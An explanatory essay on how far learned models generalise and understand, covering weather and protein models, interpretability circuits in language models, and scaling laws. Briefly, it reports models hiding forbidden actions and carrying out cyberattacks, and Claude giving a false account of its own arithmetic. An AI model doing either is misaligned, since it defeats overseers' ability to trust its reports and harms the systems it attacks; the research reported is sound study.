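Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, a study in the journal *PNAS*, tested this on a learned model called FourCastNet. They measured a cyclone's strength by the lowest air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure. From the weather of 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

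| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means cyclones of Category 3 to 5 |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
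| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each copy made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

The models trained on the full set predicted the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, all of these models' forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, while almost all of the full-data models' forecasts fell below 970 hPa.

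The models trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the shortage of data did not cause the problem. The usual scores would not have shown the problem, since all these models forecast ordinary global weather about equally well.

The models' training data also contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that condensing water vapor releases. Training on the storms outside the tropics did not help the models forecast tropical cyclones with pressures that low.

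Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Pacific cyclones predicted that all the tested Pacific storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and the same was true for the Atlantic. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the full-data models. So FourCastNet could partly generalize to strong cyclones in a new region, but not to cyclones stronger than any in its training data.

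In a similar case in April 2024, ERA5 recorded 60 mm of rain in Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the previous local maximum of 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included heavier rain from similar storms elsewhere, so the forecast may not have been extrapolation. When the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm, its Dubai forecast dropped to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure.

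They conclude that GraphCast had relied on distant storms. This experiment is less conclusive than the cyclone one because the capped data misrepresented such storms, and even a model that could extrapolate might have learned the error. But the conclusion fits the results from the two oceans.

### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

We can also change one thing in a model's atmosphere and see whether the consequences are physically realistic. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) does this with Pangu-Weather, another learned model. Hakim and Masanam took the average atmosphere for a season and added a local disturbance unlike anything in the training data. The effects spread outwards from the disturbance, although Hakim and Masanam had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in training had ruled that out.

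One experiment started Pangu-Weather with an area of low pressure several kilometres up and the air at rest. Real air would start to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would then deflect it until it circled the low. Pangu-Weather's winds did this in about six hours. They turned more slowly when the low was on the equator, where the deflection is weakest.

The other three experiments also gave realistic results. Gentle heating of the tropics produced the expected pattern of waves, and a disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into storms with fronts. Small lows in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they were more than about 5 hPa deep. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong low died out.

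The researchers compared these results with textbook physics only in broad terms and did not run a physics-based model alongside. Even so, the results are good evidence that a network can learn some real physics just by predicting the next weather map.

Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet had not learned another piece of physics. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone's winds approximately satisfy

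g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

The left side is the inward push of the air pressure, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side contains the two outward effects that balance it, one from the wind's circular path at speed V and one from the Earth's rotation, whose strength at that latitude is f. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The models trained on the full data therefore forecast strong cyclones fairly well without getting this balance right.

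Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*. In their tests, learned models and hybrids of learning and physics gave unphysical results, and they conclude that the models probably learned relationships tied to particular places. FourCastNet's partial success with unfamiliar oceans suggests that this conclusion is too broad, at least for cyclones.

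A weather model with more realistic physics can make worse forecasts. In physics-based models, smaller disturbances grow faster at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that this effect, the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, was missing from the learned models they tested. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts one hour at a time, disturbances grew more realistically than in the 24-hour version, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

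Hourly steps also give errors 24 times as many chances to build up. But the researchers saw the same trade-off in a simplified artificial atmosphere, including when they added the small-scale variables to the training data. As in the orbit experiments, the model that predicted better was less like the underlying physics.

### Newer forecasts of extremes

Many earlier learned weather models produced a single forecast. If training penalises squared error, the best single forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. Newer models generate many possible outcomes, so they can assign a 10% chance to a record-breaking day.

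In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four of these newer models with the leading European physics-based system. They were responding to Zhang and colleagues, who had found that earlier learned models underestimated how often weather records fell and by how much. In two-day-ahead forecasts of record heat in 2022, the newer models' errors were 18% to 34% lower than the physics-based system's. Where the heat broke the old record by the largest margins, they were 55% to 62% lower. The models also did well on record cold, but results for wind were mixed.

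This is good evidence against the general claim that learned models fail whenever a local record is broken, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate. The largest margins involved only 28 heat observations, and more than half of the improvement at the old record came from fewer false alarms on days when no record was broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the models' training data.

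*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, the most important new cyclone model, which Google DeepMind developed with forecasters from the US National Hurricane Center and elsewhere. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European system. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model, an improvement that took conventional forecasting about ten years to achieve.

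Alet and colleagues show that a learned model can be excellent at forecasting dangerous storms, and they say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. But besides global weather data, the model trained on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones, which they say "effectively bypasses the data scarcity of extreme events". Its success therefore doesn't show whether it could forecast a Category 5 storm after training only on weak ones.

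These models also predict a storm's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, another recent Google DeepMind model, gave better position forecasts than the European system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but tended to underestimate their peak winds.

### Proteins and altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence. It gets much of its information from related proteins. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The predictions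 are good enough for practical research. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for molecules that bind to a protein worked about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts where another molecule attaches to a protein, which matters because many drugs work by attaching to one. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position about 81% of the time. Two ångströms is little more than the length of a chemical bond. The previous best figure was 38%. When the binding site is given, AlphaFold 3 reaches 93%, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based program.

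To find out whether such models had learned why molecules bind, Masters and colleagues sabotaged the binding site. Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. The researchers altered the 11 amino acids that touch it in three ways:

- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts.
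- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar models mostly kept ATP in or near its old position, sometimes with atoms overlapping. Because the models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data. Three of the four models again hardly moved the molecule.

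They then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 combinations of a protein and a small molecule. Where it was confident, it put the molecule in its original position 78% of the time before the changes. Afterwards this fell to between 42% and 52%, a much smaller drop than the changes should have caused.

In physics-based simulations of CDK2, ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the original protein and 42% of the time with glycine, but never after the other two changes. The other two tests are therefore much stronger evidence that the models did not account for basic physics than the glycine test, where ATP might really stay in the pocket.

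The models responded somewhat better when the researchers altered the attached molecule instead. They replaced ATP's negatively charged part with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. When the molecule's charge reached +3, AlphaFold 3 and one other model moved it partly out of the pocket, but the other two hardly moved it.

Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failure. The models look up related proteins, and changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change the list of relatives. Much of the input therefore still describes a protein that binds ATP. Relying on these relatives is a sensible shortcut for natural proteins, whose relatives usually bind similar molecules, but it fails when somebody deliberately breaks the binding site.

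Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a 2026 benchmark, found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar a test case was to the training data. Boltz-2, a successor to one of the four models, can optionally apply simple physical forces, such as repulsion between atoms that are too close. But *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 had similar difficulty predicting how a mutation changes a protein's shape, especially when the change was large.

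*RumiFold* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about a different kind of model, a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. Mutating the amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the enzyme still had its function, while a control mutation had almost no effect. The researchers then kept the mutation but restored what the model had computed for those amino acids while folding the original protein. This brought back 90% of the lost "yes" answers, so the answers depended on the model's own folding of the protein. However, this test involved judging function, which is a different task from placing a molecule in a damaged pocket.

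### From narrow predictors to general intelligence

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts hurricanes better than systems that specialists spent decades improving, but it can't discuss a contract or predict a protein's structure. Success at prediction, even far beyond human ability, therefore does not imply general intelligence. Learning some of the causes behind the data does not imply it either, since Pangu-Weather seems to have done so and is no more general as a result.

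Predicting text may be different, because text covers almost everything people know and do. But then the important evidence is the model's breadth, which we have to establish by testing it in many fields.

We also can't infer that language models lack physics from the fact that these narrow models do. FourCastNet had to learn how strong a cyclone can become from weather data alone, while a language model's training text includes explanations of what makes cyclones grow. AlphaFold 3 may have failed largely because it relies on related proteins, which a language model need not do. An agent could also run the same kind of simulation that Masters and colleagues used as their check. But a language model might be able to state a law and still fail to apply it, so we have to test language models themselves to find out whether they would get the right answer.

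The cyclone experiment would be hard to repeat with a large language model. Sun and colleagues could remove every strong cyclone from the data and retrain FourCastNet because training each copy took only about a week on four graphics processors. Training a frontier language model costs far more, and removing every passage relevant to a subject would be very difficult. Researchers therefore have to invent problems that the training text is unlikely to contain, or look for the relevant knowledge inside the model.

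## What researchers find inside large language models

Training sets a language model's parameters automatically, so nobody knows in advance which of the numbers inside it relate to Texas or to addition. Interpretability researchers try to identify the computations behind a model's outputs. The probes in the Othello experiments worked only because the researchers already knew what to look for. With newer methods, researchers first break a model's activity into parts and then try to work out what each part does.

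### Finding a feature and tracing a circuit

A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they seem to be active for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. It can represent them with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, we multiply its pattern by the current activations, number by number, and add the results. The total is about 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two. The network can tell the concepts apart as long as they rarely occur together, but someone looking only at the first neuron will see it change for all three.

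Researchers call such a pattern a feature, and a set of connected parts that together perform a task a circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which has four main steps:

1. They trained a replacement model to reproduce part of the original model's calculations using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once.
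2. They labelled features by reading passages of text in which each was active. If the passages all concern Texas, "Texas" is a reasonable label.
3. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. They dropped the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings. The result, an attribution graph, is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
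4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or boosted a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

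Labelling a feature correctly takes some care. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in an earlier Claude model. It was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general would be too, so the researchers checked that it was most active only when this particular bridge came up. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. Asked about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore influences what the model writes, as well as being active when the topic comes up.

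### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

The attribution graph showed the second route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" separately activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together these led to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals.

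In their best test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. There would be no reason to expect that answer from a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

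The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Researchers who found only the shortcut might have concluded that the model was reciting a memorized answer, while those who missed it would have thought the model's reasoning simpler than it is.

This is good evidence that the model can combine separate facts, an ability people often deny to systems trained to predict text. It is weaker evidence of understanding in the fuller sense, because an ordinary database can also look up a city's state and then the state's capital. It is impressive that training on text produced this procedure without anyone writing it. But the circuit doesn't show whether the model knows what a capital is for, or what would follow if Texas moved its capital to Dallas.

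### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, rather than the method most people learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. One path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, and contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which favours answers ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

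This method works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because the last digit then determines the exact answer. Unlike the school method, it doesn't extend to long numbers, since an estimate of the sum of two eight-digit numbers would still have to be that close.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for this longer conversation contained the same features and two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

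As an explanation of addition, the model's answer was correct, and a child could use it on a new sum. As a report of what the model had just done, it was false. So a good explanation can show that a model has a usable account of a subject, but we shouldn't take it as evidence of how the model reaches its own answers. (People also often can't say how they arrived at an answer, so this failure doesn't set the model apart as much as it might seem to.)

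The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted about 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end of the period, minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

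This reuse is better evidence of understanding than the sum itself. The model detects that tables and citations call for addition, then uses the same part for all of them. The detection may be the more interesting half of the skill, but Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how it works.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favourable conclusion after studying four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they ran it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", saved the activations, and inserted them one part at a time into the first calculation. They counted a part as important if inserting its activation shifted the model towards the wrong answer.

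About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others depended on whether the first number was even. Each rule slightly raises the score of the answers that fit it. The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158, which fits several rules, and their small contributions add up.

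To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. When the model made mistakes, it still had plenty of relevant rules, but on average they supported the correct answer slightly less than when it got the problem right.

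The researchers conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. They also followed one model through its training and found that it accumulated these rules gradually from early on and never replaced them with something more general. They therefore think that improving models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to training or network design.

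The finding is convincing, but that recommendation goes beyond it. Llama3-8B receives "226" as a single token and has to produce "158" as a single token, without writing any working in between. It can hardly calculate digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models which split numbers into digits might behave differently. A person who has to answer instantly also estimates and checks the last digit. If a model can write out its working, each step requires only one-digit addition, which a modest set of rules can handle reliably. The researchers examined how a model calculates without writing anything down, but current models do much of their mathematics in writing or with tools.

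The two arithmetic studies also differ less than their titles suggest. Both found separate parts of a model handling rough size and numerical patterns in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues emphasise that the model reuses these parts elsewhere, while Nikankin and colleagues emphasise that the parts don't form a general procedure, and both can be true of the same model.

### The same picture from two different networks

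A model made of many partial rules might still be right every time. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built an example to address why the partial rules would matter in that case.

Kumar and colleagues used very small networks that each draw one image. Such a network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15 and letting the program vary them. Over many generations, the visitors arrived at a skull. The researchers then took a network with the same design but random parameters, and used standard training to make it draw a skull that looks identical.

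The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and separate neurons correspond to the mouth or the eyes. The trained network builds the two halves separately out of irregular patches, and nothing symmetrical appears until the final picture. Changing one parameter in the Picbreeder network might open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

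Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye, in several unconnected pieces (fractured), and changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent (entangled). They suspect that large language models have the same defect, and that it makes them worse at learning new things and at extending ideas into areas with little data.

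The two skull networks show that a network can produce perfect outputs without having orderly internals, and unlike Block's lookup table, both networks exist. They give the same output for every input, so their internal differences matter only when something changes the network, for instance when it has to learn a second skull. The claim is therefore about learning, and we could accept it without denying that a model performs well on what it already does.

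It is much less clear that the example applies to language models. The trained network was given every point of a single picture, so it never had to predict anything new and gained little by learning the symmetry. Like the orbit model, it was under much less pressure to learn general rules than a language model is. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified network, and leave that experiment for later. Picbreeder's users also probably preferred symmetrical pictures, which gave the Picbreeder network help that the trained network lacked.

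Their direct evidence from language models is mixed. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials. This suggests that it had separate procedures for adding different objects. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape.

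Kumar and colleagues argue that when such an error disappears, the disorder may remain but be better hidden. That is possible, but it means that correct behaviour cannot count against their hypothesis, so any evidence against it has to come from inside a model. They cite the two paths for 36 + 59 as an example of disorder, yet the reuse of one addition feature in sums, tables and citations is close to the opposite of fracture. They also expect models to be clumsy at the frontiers of knowledge, where little text exists. The AI proofs of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction, at least in mathematics.

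### Grades of understanding

If one model contains general features, two-step reasoning, shortcuts and partial rules, asking whether it understands may be too crude. Beckmann and Queloz propose grading understanding by the kind of mechanism that produces the model's output. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

| Grade | What the model has inside | Example |
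|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Links between features that reflect particular facts and keep track of changes | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | A compact circuit that replaces a collection of memorised facts | A small network that discovers a rule for its arithmetic data |

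The best evidence for the third grade comes from a phenomenon called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network can suddenly start solving the new ones too. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as we would expect if one rule had replaced a long list of cases. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

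On this scheme, we should grade the mechanism that produced a particular answer, rather than language models as a class. The Austin circuit would count as the second grade, with a shortcut alongside it. The addition circuit is harder to place. It works on many sums that were not in the training data, so it is more than a set of facts, but it lacks the single compact rule that the third grade seems to require.

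The proposal fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict, and it helps explain why a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. But someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, or contact with the physical world, will say that these grades measure something other than understanding. The proposal is also hard to apply, because we can grade an answer only if we know how the model produced it, and researchers know this for very few answers.

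### How much researchers can explain

Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic. To get this figure, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer. The figure applies to four-token problems that the model had answered correctly, and it measures how well they located the calculation, which is easier than explaining it.

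Lindsey and colleagues studied a much wider range of tasks, and estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even in those they captured only a small part of the mechanism. Their method also doesn't explain why the model's attention draws information from some earlier tokens rather than others, and in one case this left out a crucial step. We can't combine a quarter of the prompts with 96% of one skill into a single share of behaviour explained, but the share for everything a model does would clearly be low.

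Results from one prompt carry over to others only in part. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as independent of language, 20 were active in all three cases, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three diagrams. In another study, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line of a rhyming couplet that ended with that word. So a model that outputs one word at a time can plan ahead. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some cases. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems, the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

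These prompts are all short, and an attribution graph explains the choice of one token. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, studying a graph for each token would take at least 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and most of the graphs would probably not yield a clear answer. Researchers would not need to examine every token, but they would need some other way to find the important ones.

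### Priorities in late 2026

Some recent tools trade detail for speed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a way to read which concepts a model represents at each layer. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if we slightly changed each input. An earlier version averaged these tables over many positions in text, some of which gave very noisy results. The new version groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary. As with the Othello probes, finding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it.

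Anthropic also reports finding a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output, and has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. These translations could be very useful, but the addition example shows that a model can give a plausible but wrong account of itself, so researchers have reason to check them by intervening in the model.

A more optimistic view is that the networks are simpler than most researchers assumed. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay in which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that networks mostly don't use superposition. In his audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability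 Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes the work as controversial. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly without first building a replacement model, but they would still have to explain how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues could label nine in ten of the neurons they studied, and found that together they formed a bag of heuristics.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a note of 3 December, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the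 past year, it has concentrated on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Their written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes interpretability more necessary, but it also means that researchers can study more of what they want to explain only with interpretability methods, which are incomplete. Neither team appears to expect a full explanation soon, though the change of priorities doesn't show that one is impossible.

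Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that because we don't understand these internal mechanisms, we can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that a model's creators didn't intend. Forecasts of larger models' abilities therefore mostly extend trends in measured performance.

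## Scaling trends and sudden gains on tests

People who forecast AI's abilities mostly extrapolate from two kinds of trend. One is models' error in predicting text, which falls so regularly as models grow that developers can estimate it before training. The other is performance on tasks people care about, which has risen much less evenly.

### A formula for prediction error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power spent on training. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models. They published it in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022):

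L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token, in natural logarithms as in the ice cube example. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, so it estimates how unpredictable the text itself is. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited data. A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the measurements, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the extra error shrinks as N and D grow.

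The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the paper's charts and found that these numbers fit it poorly. Their corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

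L = 1.817 + 482/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.348 + 2,085/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.366 ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The same calculation for other models gives the following losses.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
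| No limits | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took about as much computing power to train as Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better with a quarter of the parameters because it trained on far more text. The formula is very useful for deciding how to divide computing power between model size and training text.

The formula is less reliable for predicting the effects of much further scaling. The two sets of constants predict almost the same losses for Gopher and Chinchilla, but the first puts Chinchilla 0.25 above the lowest possible loss and the second only 0.16. Refitting the formula to the same experiments therefore cut the estimated improvement left from further scaling by more than a third. The formula doesn't explain why the exponents are about a third, so it gives no independent way to tell which limit is right.

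### From lower error to particular skills

A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average. Training a model ten times larger on ten times the data takes about 100 times the computing power and raises this probability to about 15%. The average doesn't show which tokens improved. A model can gain a valuable skill while its loss barely changes, as with the piece of physics that affects one token in 10,000.

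Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a falling loss leads to predictable gains on tests. Of 46 tasks from an earlier project, only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

The trends also depended on details that should not matter much. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection of web text looked better at answering questions about a conversation than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another, which used more answer choices and differed in several other ways.

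The 39% probably doesn't apply to frontier models. One of the two projects used models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and a test can seem to show no trend because the models are too similar. For example, Lourie and colleagues found a trend on one set of yes-or-no questions once they included a wider range of models. They also think better methods may make scores easier to predict.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Models trained on the same data that have the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. Loss is therefore a good summary of how much a model has learned from a given body of text, and we can estimate a new model's abilities from those of a tested model with the same loss. But a forecast concerns a loss that no model has reached, so there is no tested model to compare with.

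The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which the 2022 experiments did not include.

### Sudden gains and the scoring rule

Test scores sometimes stay flat as models get larger and then rise suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, made this pattern famous. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

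Some of this suddenness comes from the choice of models. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is more than 13 times the size of the second. With several models between the second and third, the rise might have looked more gradual.

Schaeffer and colleagues raised a more general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

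| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

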